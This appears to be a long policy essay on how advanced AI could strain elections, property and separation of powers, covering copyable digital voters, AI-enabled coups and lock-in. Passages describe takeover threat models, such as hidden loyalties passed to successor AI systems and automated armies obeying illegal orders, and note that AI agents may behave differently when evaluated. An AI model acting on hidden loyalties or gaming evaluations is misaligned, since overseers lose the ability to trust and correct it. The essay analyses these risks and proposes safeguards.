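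Industry gave ordinary people that power. Factories brought workers together, which helped them organise, and a strike by miners or railwaymen could halt much of the economy. States also needed millions of men for their armies, and Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 in the last year of the First World War. Advanced AI could take this power away. If machines dug the coal and fought the wars, a general strike would do the government little harm. Forethought applies a similar argument to moral change. Liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. If so, they might not last in an economy where human labour has no value.

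Goldstein and Salib answer that people who lost their jobs would keep their votes, and mass unemployment would create a majority in favour of redistribution. People who received redistributed income would remain the main customers, so companies would keep producing what these people wanted. They also think comparative advantage might preserve well-paid human work, although gains from trade would not necessarily provide a living wage.

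Goldstein and Salib disagree with *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, about what a state does when it no longer depends on its citizens' labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits to have little incentive to represent the public, like the governments of some oil states. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory of such "rentier states" was about income from abroad that a small part of the population could collect. A Gulf government that owns the oil needs only a few people to sell it, but a government that taxes privately owned AI would still need the cooperation of the owners, who could withhold it if AI were widely owned by citizens. Even if a single company owned every AI, voters could elect a government to tax, regulate or expropriate it.

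Norway, which Goldstein and Salib also mention, shows that large oil revenues need not make a government unresponsive. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has always needed Norwegians as soldiers, police and engineers. The case for redistribution through voting is therefore reasonably strong where elections remain effective. But it does not explain why a company that controlled all the AI would let itself be expropriated, since the company could refuse if the police and army ran on its systems.

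The speed of technological change is a further problem for the precedent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They think it could do so in a decade even if AI did not improve itself and computing power stopped growing, provided that AI could substitute for human researchers. Britain took 96 years to get from the first Reform Act to equal votes for women. If the same amount of technological change came in a decade, reformers would have about two parliamentary terms to respond.

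Forethought concludes that by default there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, so people must improve slow institutions and agree to share power beforehand. In Goldstein and Salib's best historical example, reformers had decades to make such changes.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls "viatopia", an intermediate state from which a society could steer itself towards a wonderful outcome. Such a society would have abundance, scientific knowledge, little risk of catastrophe, many options still open and better ways of making collective decisions. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill argued against aiming directly at a particular utopia because people do not know enough about the best future and might lock in mistakes they cannot yet see. Goldstein and Salib value elections for much the same reason.

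Goldstein and Salib object mainly to MacAskill's formal definition, under which a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50 percent of the best feasible outcome. They compare two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy, with a 20 percent chance of reaching a society worth 50 percent of the maximum. If failure is worth nothing, this strategy is worth 10 percent on average. The liberal strategy would certainly reach 45 percent, so it is better on average, but only the coup could produce a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't certain which strategy MacAskill would choose.

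The example is a good argument against maximising the chance of crossing a threshold, but defining a viatopia does not require maximising that chance. A person can call 50 percent a good target and still prefer a guaranteed 45 percent to an average of 10 percent. MacAskill also recommends guarding against AI-assisted coups and giving citizens AI advisers, which suggests he would reject the coup. The disagreement is more about how to judge liberal democracy, against a description of success or only against the alternatives, than about liberal democracy itself.

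The "long reflection", which Ord and MacAskill have defended, would be a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, worked out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that it could prevent moral errors comparable to spreading slavery to the stars, and could lead people to valuable choices that seem strange at first. Goldstein and Salib worry about how anyone would enforce the wait. At 3 percent annual growth, an economy grows more than 360-fold in 200 years. A society that wanted 200 years to prepare for such changes would have to prevent them during that time, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement.

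This objection assumes the reflection would be long. According to Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), MacAskill suggested in 2018 that ten billion people might debate for 10,000 years, but by 2026 he thought superintelligence might shorten the process considerably. Torges has the impression that some thinkers now take seriously a reflection lasting only weeks or months. A pause of a few months would need far less coercion than one of two centuries.

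Torges doubts that AI can speed up all of this reflection. He separates learning, which AI can speed up enormously, from "becoming", his term for changing what one values. An AI might simulate a man for a million years and report that he would eventually give up his desire for revenge. Hearing this would not make him give it up, because he would still have to go through the experiences that would change his mind, and those take roughly as long as they do now. If Torges is right, the choice is between a long reflection, with the restrictions Goldstein and Salib fear, and a short one that yields more facts but little change in values.

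People could also let AI do the reflecting and act on its conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, recommends handing over most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their priorities in response to moral arguments, once people have aligned and tested them thoroughly. Goldstein and Salib would let such an AI argue for its conclusions in public, like anyone else, but would give it no special power to carry them out. They think it might persuade few people if its ideas were very strange. Torges adds that people would still face the question of values, because someone must first choose among an AI that serves people's present values, one that serves the values they might later adopt, and one that follows moral truths they may dislike.

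Goldstein and Salib suggest that liberal societies have been conducting a long reflection for centuries, through argument, elections and changing tastes. It has worked best where the victims could take part. Forethought points out that people who suffered discrimination achieved much of the progress against it by protesting, striking and organising. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Engineers might design digital minds that never complain about servitude, even if the servitude were wrong. Selectorate theory and the threat of revolt give leaders no reason to care about beings that can neither vote nor fight, so the longtermists' demand for deliberate moral thought is most persuasive in these cases.

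### When there is nothing to trade

Goldstein and Salib care less than MacAskill and Moorhouse about improving people's values, because markets can satisfy people whose values are selfish or wrong. Markets do this best if people with different values can trade. For example, one group might want a comfortable human civilisation in the Milky Way, while another might want to fill as much space as possible with happy beings. If the first group keeps the Milky Way and the second takes the other galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants.

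MacAskill and Moorhouse think such bargains may fail if both sides have preferences that are linear in resources, meaning they value the billionth galaxy as much as the first, and do not discount the future, so they lose nothing by waiting. Suppose two groups each hold 50 galaxies and want to build entirely different things in as many as they can. Any galaxy one group gains is a galaxy the other loses, so no trade of galaxies helps both. Similar values do not guarantee a bargain either. Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but have different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares about the environment.

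Goldstein and Salib answer that the groups can still trade work and ideas. One might specialise in propulsion and the other in turning matter into computers. Both would gain, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year, and faster ships could get to some of them in time. This argument applies while the groups are still expanding and inventing, but not once technology has reached its limits and each group can do everything for itself.

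A shared goal could keep trade worthwhile even then. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention "hybrid goods", such as a society that is both blissful and wise, which might nearly satisfy both people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a case with linear preferences, in which everyone most wants simulations of themselves but also places a little value on a substance called "consensium", no matter who makes it. Suppose a million people have one unit of resources each, and each person values a unit of consensium a thousandth as much as a unit spent on their own simulations. Each person gets a value of 1 if everyone spends privately, but 1,000 if everyone makes consensium, because each person values all million units.

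But nobody would have a selfish reason to keep that agreement. Someone who secretly switched back to simulations would gain 1 and lose only a thousandth, since everyone else would still be producing consensium. If all million did the same, each would end up with 1 again. They could prevent this with a compulsory tax, so even a society that had finished inventing things would need an authority strong enough to collect it from the most powerful members.

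## One person, one vote when voters can be copied

Goldstein and Salib expect digital minds to fit into markets more easily than into elections. A single trader with good software can already direct millions of share transactions a day, and markets still function. Elections are more fragile because "one person, one vote" relies on conditions that nobody has had to write into a constitution: voters are separate people, officials can count them, and a new voter takes about eighteen years to produce. Parents also have little control over how their children will eventually vote. Copying a digital mind would produce another adult voter almost at once, with the same opinions as the original.

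*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that copying could bring about population changes in a fraction of a human lifetime that would take people centuries. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and gives the vote to one million digital minds, whose number doubles every month. After *t* months there are 2^*t* million digital minds. The last column of the table shows each voter's equal share of a fixed fund of 1 trillion dollars a year.

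| Months | Digital voters | Digital share of the electorate | Yearly payment to each voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1% | $9,900 |
| 6 | 64 million | 39% | $6,100 |
| 7 | 128 million | 56% | $4,400 |
| 12 | 4,096 million | 98% | $240 |

The digital voters become the majority after seven months. If they doubled once a year instead, it would take them seven years. A human group that started at the same size and grew by 3 percent a year would need about 156 years, assuming the rest of the population stayed the same size. By the end of the first year, the payment is far too small for a person to live on, though it might support a digital mind that runs slowly on cheap hardware. Shulman and Bostrom add that democratic principles would entitle such a majority to control these payments and the system of property rights, on which Hanson's human owners would depend.

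Nobody in this example is trying to cheat, but someone who wanted to could do it cheaply. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and an election is likely to be decided by a million votes, a candidate could run a million loyal copies on polling day for $24 million, much less than an American presidential campaign costs. Requiring voters to have lived in the country for six months would raise the cost to about $4.4 billion, but running the copies at a thousandth of normal speed might cut it to $4.4 million.

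### What equal votes are for

Equal voting expresses the principle that no citizen counts for more than another. Shulman and Bostrom extend this principle to digital minds by proposing that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. An emulation of a citizen would then have as good a claim to a vote as the citizen, and so would a copy of the emulation.

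Giving people equal standing is still a sound aim, but giving each person one vote may no longer achieve it. Suppose Ann, a digital mind, makes 999 copies of herself who all want what she wants. Each of the thousand has one vote, and so does her neighbour Ben, but Ann's wishes carry a thousand times as much weight as his. If the copies are people with lives of their own, Ben is outnumbered as members of minorities always have been, but if they are only extensions of Ann, she has voted a thousand times.

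Officials would also have to decide what counts as one voter. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in a second place. Engineers sometimes run one program on three computers so that it keeps working if one fails, and a mind with this protection could claim either one vote or three. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, which favours three votes. But they also suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights collectively.

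Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from resources than any human can, and list fast copying among the ways to create one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this fails to distinguish one mind whose claims outweigh a person's from many minds whose claims do so only in total. The distinction matters for voting because the digital majority in the table consists of ordinary citizens with one vote each, whose power comes entirely from their numbers. A single mind with much stronger claims than a person would challenge equal votes more directly, although democracies have never given extra votes to citizens who would enjoy the benefits more.

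Votes also gather information, and here copying does measurable damage. Condorcet's theorem, that a majority judges better than one voter, assumes that the voters judge independently. Score each voter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let each be right with probability *p*. If the *n* voters are independent, the share who are right has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*n*, which shrinks as the electorate grows. If every pair of voters has correlation *r*, the variance becomes

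*p(1−p) × (1 + (n−1)r) / n.*

*Odds Law* (2026) derives from this the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary by the same amount:

*n / (1 + (n−1)r).*

For 1,000 copies with *r* = 0.9, the denominator is 900.1, so the copies carry about as much information as 1.1 independent voters. Increasing the number to a million would add almost nothing, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. The formula describes how much the vote share varies rather than how likely the majority is to be right, but it roughly indicates how little each extra copy contributes.

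Current AI systems already behave like this. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard questions to teams of up to 30 copies of a small language model. On one multiple-choice test, the correlation between answers was about 0.97 before the copies saw each other's work, and after debate thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. On mathematics problems with open answers, thirty copies that could not see each other's solutions produced as much variety as about six independent ones, though much of that variety was different wrong answers. Debate reduced the figure to 1.8. Of the remedies they tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit on how many independent members a team was equivalent to.

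Agreement among copies can therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong on about one question in twenty million. With a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden factors behind their answers, they would all be wrong on about one question in 66, and no one could detect the error from the unanimous vote alone.

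If the 128 million digital voters were copies of one mind and always voted alike, that mind's judgment alone would decide every election. If it were right 60 percent of the time and the human majority 90 percent, adding the copies would lower the electorate's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent. If it were right 99 percent of the time, accuracy would rise, but people could get the same benefit by asking for its advice.

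Human voters are not independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people share evidence, concepts and even hot courtrooms, and that a secret ballot does not remove the effect of these common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. If every pair of the 100 million human voters had a correlation of 0.01, they would count for no more than 100 independent voters. Yet nobody proposes to take a vote away from identical twins or from people who read the same newspaper. Copies would also grow apart with experience, and one that had lived separately for twenty years might judge more independently than a loyal human partisan. Correlation is therefore a poor reason to deny any particular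 copy a vote, though it does make a landslide among copies weaker evidence that they are right.

Elections also have to give the losers a reason to hand over power peacefully. Goldstein and Salib point out that losers accept a result because they expect another chance to win. After the seventh month, human voters could still have that chance if the digital voters were copied from many originals and disagreed about taxes and war as people do. Parties would then compete for both groups. If the digital voters formed a single bloc, humans who opposed it would never have another chance to win.

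The losers of an election can also use the vote count to estimate roughly what would happen if they fought, since the larger side often wins. Copying makes vote counts a worse guide to fighting strength. A million copies created for polling day and deleted the next morning cannot defend the result, so a party that lost to them might expect to win by force. Excluding digital minds from voting altogether could also be dangerous, because they might be able to take power by force but could not win it in an election.

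### The price of each remedy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a trilemma in which a society must deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify for a vote, or let voting power go to whoever is willing and able to pay for copies. The last option wastes resources, since if two parties each bought a million voters, the votes would cancel out. It also sidelines anyone too poor or too scrupulous to take part. Goldstein and Salib add that this option would destroy leaders' incentive to provide public goods, because a leader would need to please only the people who could afford the most computing power. The serious proposals all restrict either votes or copying.

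Refusing the vote to every digital mind would leave elections as they are. This would harm nobody if digital minds have no interests of their own. But if some are as conscious as people are, the rule would create a permanent class that is governed without a vote, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such discrimination would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. A citizen who became an emulation would also lose her vote.

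Goldstein and Salib suggest a narrower rule, which would deny the vote to AIs designed to do a particular person's bidding because their votes would only duplicate that person's. To apply this rule, someone would have to test each mind for independence. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and a government could abuse a test of independence in the same way.

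Limits on copying would let every existing mind keep a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that any society would then ration births or make parents post a bond for each child's upkeep, so similar rules for digital minds need not be discriminatory. Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcing such rules would require monitoring any hardware able to house digital minds, including private computers. A digital mind could make the inspections less intrusive by reporting any crime it found and then erasing its memory of the search. They would also allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, even copies with the same moral status as everyone else, because otherwise there would be an incentive to break the law.

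A limit on population growth that protects incomes may not keep digital voters from becoming the majority. To keep incomes from falling, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that parents set aside enough money for each new mind. They would allow some exceptions while the economy grows, provided that the population grows no faster than the economy. If output doubled every month, as Hanson thinks it might, the population could also double every month and still meet that condition, and digital voters would be the majority after seven months.

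Goldstein and Salib also mention requiring new minds to differ randomly in ideology. If a copy were as likely to oppose its maker as to agree, copying would no longer be a way to buy votes, and votes would be less correlated. But a regulator would have to choose the range of opinions that new citizens could hold. Their alternative, building basic liberal values into each new mind, would give the state even more influence over its electorate. Shulman and Bostrom partly defend this kind of design on the grounds that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's natural inclinations alone. That answers the objection that designing a mind's preferences is always wrong, but a government that designs its voters could still use that power to stay in office.

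Votes could instead belong to lineages. In a scheme that Bostrom and colleagues describe, present voters keep their votes, and anyone who creates a new person, biological or digital, shares their own vote with that person. Each lineage's total stays constant, so it gains no votes by copying its members. In the example, the digital minds would still have one million votes between them after a year, and each would have 1/4,096 of a vote. A couple with four grown children would have two votes among the six of them. The founding lineages would keep their shares for ever, and a copy who had disagreed with its original for a century would still have only a small fraction of a vote. Officials would also have to trace the ancestry of minds that might have merged.

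Goldstein and Salib mention a cap on the combined vote share of all AIs. Under a cap of 30 percent, human voters would keep 70 percent of the vote however many copies anyone made. But if the digital voters voted together, humans could outvote them only when more than 71 percent of humans agreed, which is rare in a contested election. Digital minds would also still have a reason to copy themselves, because the one that made the most copies would control the 30 percent.

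Separate chambers for humans and digital minds would protect each group better, because a law would need the consent of both. Goldstein and Salib compare voting rules of this kind to the US Senate, where Wyoming has as many seats as California, which has about 68 times as many people. That inequality has lasted a long time, though many Americans object to it. If the chambers disagreed, existing law would stay in place, whichever group it favoured. Delays would be worse for digital minds running a thousand times faster than a person, since they would experience a six-month debate in the human chamber as 500 years. Someone would also have to decide which chamber represented emulated humans.

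Votes could also be weighted by how fast a mind runs, as Hanson has suggested. A million copies running at a thousandth of human speed would then have 1,000 votes between them. This would prevent anyone from inflating the electorate with slow copies, which cost the least to run. But a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would get 1,000 votes, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the scheme would favour minds that could afford to run fast or whose jobs required it.

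A government could instead try to use the jury formula to weight votes by independence, so that a thousand nearly identical copies shared 1.1 votes. But the government would have to know how each copy voted, which would end the secret ballot, and copies could gain votes by pretending to disagree. If officials applied the formula consistently, close-knit human communities would lose votes too.

Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to be in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. The rules would have to be adopted quickly, because if an amendment needed two-thirds of the vote, the digital voters in the example could block it by the sixth month. Goldstein and Salib argue that everyone should prefer rules against manipulating the electorate if a contest to manipulate it would be costly, uncertain and possibly ruinous. A group that expected to win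 a copying race would have less reason to agree, so the rules would be easiest to pass before anyone knew who could copy fastest.

### Which way copying pushes

The choice between these remedies depends partly on values that people do not share. Bostrom and colleagues propose a method for making some progress anyway, which they call a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point of a space, as a weather map does with the wind. In their version the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way a new circumstance should move someone who starts from that position. They write this as

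*f_Y(X),*

where *X* is the emphasis a person now gives to some goal, *Y* is the set of new circumstances, and *f_Y(X)* is the emphasis the same person should give it in those circumstances.

In their basic income example, the world economy grows 50 to 75 times larger, so 5 percent of its output could pay everyone 40,000 dollars a year. A keen supporter of basic income and a mild opponent would then both have more reason to favour it than they do today, even if they still disagreed about equality, because it would pay more and take a smaller share of output.

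Copying can push people with very different politics towards more control over either votes or the creation of voters, though some may move further than others. Imagine an egalitarian who wants one equal vote for every person, digital or not, a traditionalist who thinks politics should serve only human beings, and a libertarian who thinks the state should leave reproduction alone. Today none of them wants a law about how fast voters may multiply. Once voters can be copied, the egalitarian has a reason to want some restriction, because anyone could buy more votes by paying for copies. The traditionalist wants one to keep humans from being outnumbered. The libertarian will like it least, but has to weigh the freedom to copy against the risk that a majority created within months will vote away everyone else's freedoms.

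The method does not settle which of these to control. The egalitarian would rather limit copying than weaken anyone's vote, while the libertarian might prefer the reverse. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if every ideology reacted to a new circumstance in its own way, *f* would be just a "lookup table", and it comes close to that here. The method also gives little guidance on how far to go. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later work, since these would depend on who was acting and what they could do.

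They also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. Cheap copying gives each faction a stronger reason to copy itself before its rivals do, but a race would leave most factions worse off, so "copy faster" does not qualify as a recommendation.

Some moral positions may not favour restriction. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give all resources to digital minds if they could make better use of them, and might welcome a digital majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. The utilitarian would get nearly everything they want, and in an astronomically rich world ordinary people might get more than 90 percent of what they want. But a digital majority could later vote to take the humans' share.

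*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* makes a deeper objection to Bostrom and Shulman's propositions, which is that they adapt the language of human rights to new circumstances even though the basic categories of that language would not survive an intelligence explosion. The objection also applies to the vector field, which compares how much weight someone should give to equal votes before and after a change. If minds merged and divided as freely as Vinge imagined, the goal of equal votes would no longer refer to anything.

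## Divided power when officials and soldiers are machines

Elections choose officials but do not keep them within the powers of their office. James Madison explained how a constitution might do so in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. He wanted each branch of government to have the legal means to resist the others, such as the president's veto, and the people in each branch to have a personal motive to use those means. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. For example, a senator has a personal motive to defend the Senate's powers because his own importance depends on them.

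Madison's principle is that nobody should hold all the powers of government. He said this required separate offices with real powers and ambitious people to hold them. He could take for granted that many people carry out a government's orders and that any of them can refuse. When a court orders a prisoner's release against the president's wishes, it relies on jailers to open the door. When the president orders soldiers to close the legislature, the legislature relies on them to disobey.

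In *Federalist* No. 46, Madison considered whether a federal government could subdue the states by force. He estimated that no country could keep more than about one person in a hundred under arms. That would limit the United States to an army of 25,000 or 30,000 men, who would face a militia of nearly half a million. This limit would not apply to an army of machines, because its size would depend on factories rather than population.

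### One night in Seoul

On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, although the country faced no war or comparable emergency. A majority of the National Assembly's 300 members can vote to end martial law. The Constitutional Court's judgment, translated in Korean TOPIK's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025), describes how the president tried to prevent such a vote. Police sealed off the Assembly, and some members had to climb over the walls. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. The president thought too few members had arrived for a vote, so he told the head of the army's special forces and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside.

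The soldiers did not drag the lawmakers out. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, reports that all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, which ended six hours after it began. The court removed Yoon from office the following April. Hong (2025), in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, notes that the eight justices were unanimous. They credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

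The soldiers therefore helped stop the president without an open mutiny. People can arrive late, misunderstand an order or search the wrong corridor, and a commander can rarely prove they did it on purpose. A machine would do none of these things unless someone had designed it to.

Human refusal does not always stop an order. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The leadership replaced and later imprisoned him, other officers led the troops in, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

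Whether a seizure of power succeeds depends largely on how many people have to obey and how independently they decide. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent if they decide independently, but 90 percent if they are copies of one machine and decide alike. Human officers fall in between because they watch one another, which is why plotters try to look certain to win.

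### How automation removes the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a very small group, or even one person, could seize power once machines can do the work of soldiers and officials. Competition with other countries would push armies to replace soldiers with machines, and somebody would have to decide whose orders the machines follow. The head of state is usually the lawful commander, so demanding that the machines obey him would sound reasonable. In one of their scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which comes first, and the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

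Automating civilian work would make strikes and resignations ineffective too. The ruler could even dismiss the allies who had helped him gain power, which no dictator has been able to do completely.

A clear and lawful chain of command would not rule out a coup. The head of an AI company might have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors until some of them were running an army. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outplan everyone else. Forethought adds that a coup would not require a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. All these routes require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the military routes also require robots that can fully replace soldiers, which no army has yet.

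People could lose the power to refuse without any coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. They think this need has mattered even to dictatorships, and mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. AI would reduce the state's need for people in each of these roles. Companies' AI systems would earn the taxable profits, machines would watch and police the population, and officials would ask AI what the law required and how to draft it.

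Each step in automating a government could look like an improvement. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and services might get better. Machine officials and soldiers wouldn't take bribes or build power bases of their own, and a government that refused to use them would fall behind its rivals. But the courts and the legislature could stay open while fewer and fewer people inside them were able to refuse.

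*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If that progress stopped before robots could replace human soldiers, the soldiers could still refuse orders.

### Work, taxes and the vote

The need for ordinary people's work may also explain why they have the vote. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about 200. An Athenian critic of democracy in the fifth century BC conceded that the poor had some claim to power because they rowed the warships.

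In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites extend the vote because they face the threat of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why industry made democracy less frightening to the rich. Land is easy to confiscate and divide among farmers, but a car factory is worth much less in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also need educated workers, so they gain something from the schools their taxes pay for.

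Full automation would undo much of this. Owners would gain nothing from an educated workforce. If most people lived on public payments, they would have more reason to vote for large transfers, and the rich would have more to fear from elections. A data centre that ran without staff would also be easier to confiscate than a factory whose managers and engineers might leave.

The theory is hard to test because industrial societies differ from farming ones in many ways at once. The historical record is also inconclusive. Many trends have reversed after two centuries, though the spread of states has not.

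Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since they can fund themselves without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, even after he accounted for income. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui studied oil discoveries, whose size depends mostly on geology. He estimated that a find of 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades.

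Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that researchers who compare countries with one another can mistake older differences for effects of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it exported any oil. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records that go back as far as 1800, and found that countries did not become more autocratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Some of their estimates suggested that countries became less autocratic.

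Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They concluded that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely only since the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that foreign companies had been keeping.

That result can support either side of the argument about AI. Goldstein and Salib distinguish a state that owns its oil from one that taxes private AI companies, and the timing fits their view that ownership matters. But governments also received far more money after the 1970s. If the effect came from the money, heavy taxes on private AI could have the same effect as state ownership.

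These studies can test only the importance of taxes, because every oil state has still needed human soldiers. Libya was already exporting oil in 1969, when army officers overthrew its king. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, 2015) found that oil helps dictatorships last mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats, and that it raises military spending, which may deter coups. A ruler with an automated army would not need to buy his officers' loyalty, so he might be safer than any oil monarch has been.

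### Rule without successors

Dictatorships have so far ended because the dictator died, his successors wanted something else, his soldiers changed sides or an enemy defeated him. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could eliminate all of these causes. The result would be lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to remove.

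They first argue that human institutions drift because each generation understands the founders a little differently, whereas machines can copy digital information exactly and repair it. An institution might keep 11 copies of its goals, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in a given year, and restore any damaged copy every year from the majority. If the copies are damaged independently, most of them will be damaged in the same year about once every two quadrillion years.

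Even a perfectly preserved text can be read in new ways, so the institution would also store the minds that interpret it. When a dispute arose, it could restart an original copy of one of these minds and ask what the founders had meant. AI systems would carry out the institution's goals without ageing or retiring, and could check one another for drift from those goals. If the institution also had no serious rival, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

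Goldstein and Salib object that the argument requires a "dominant institution" whose economic and military power no rival can contest, and that no such institution has ever existed. They conclude that lock-in depends mostly on politics and only secondarily on technology. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist to prevent anyone from becoming dominant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create such an institution. But Goldstein and Salib see no reason why groups with different values would agree to something so permanent when they could use ordinary contracts and laws.

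They are right that durable storage does not give anyone power. But the historical record is weak evidence, since every past ruler needed soldiers who could desert. Automation would also weaken their other safeguard, the separation of powers. And a dominant institution need not begin with an agreement. Forethought describes how someone could seize the country with the most advanced AI and use its lead to control other countries.

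Goldstein and Salib are also less worried about lock-in because they are confident that markets can serve people with bad values. But that confidence is justified only if the locked-in values include respect for markets and elections, and a ruler who had locked in his own power would need neither.

### Machines bound by law

If machines replace the officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, designers could try to build the ability to refuse into the machines. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, explains why this would be more than a technical fix. AI agents will be subjects of the law, since their actions either comply with it or break it. They will also use the law, by making contracts and perhaps bringing lawsuits, and help to write, interpret and enforce it.

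Punishment may not work on such agents. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, people may be unable to switch off a more capable system, and nobody knows whether the threat of being switched off would deter it. Kolt turns instead to what Hart called the "internal point of view", in which a person treats a rule as a standard for judging conduct, including their own, and follows it even when nobody is watching. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed "law-following AI", designed to obey human law in this way. One version would forbid an AI system to do anything that would be illegal if a person did it. Britain takes this approach to self-driving cars.

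Machines of this kind could be better than soldiers at refusing orders. When General Xu refused, he went to prison and his troops marched without him. A machine has no career to protect, and every replacement would refuse the same order. The identical copies in the example of the 20 commanders were dangerous because they would all obey, but they would all refuse if their makers got the design right.

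Illegal orders can be hard to recognize. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law. The court ruled 122 days after the declaration on whether a real emergency had existed and whether the cabinet had properly discussed the declaration, but the soldiers had only a few hours to decide whether to obey. A military AI trained simply to follow the law could have accepted the president's account of the emergency, and in a real emergency it could reject a lawful order. A narrower rule, such as never using force to stop a legislature from meeting, would be much easier to apply, but a careful plotter could look for a method it did not cover.

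It would also be hard to test whether machines would refuse to take part in a coup. Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, so a machine that refused in every exercise might still obey in a real coup. Forethought adds that armies design their current AI systems to follow instructions, while human operators answer for the legality of what the systems do. Commanders may not want to give up that arrangement for machines that sometimes overrule them.

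Whoever wrote the rules for when machines refuse orders would also gain a kind of veto over the government. If one company wrote those rules for an army's machines, it could stop an elected president from defending the country.

### Dividing control of the machines

Forethought proposes dividing control of military AI among several bodies. Orders could pass through several officials or need the approval of more than one, perhaps with a veto for judges, so that nobody could direct enough machines to stage a coup. Governments would also buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems could not spread through the whole army.

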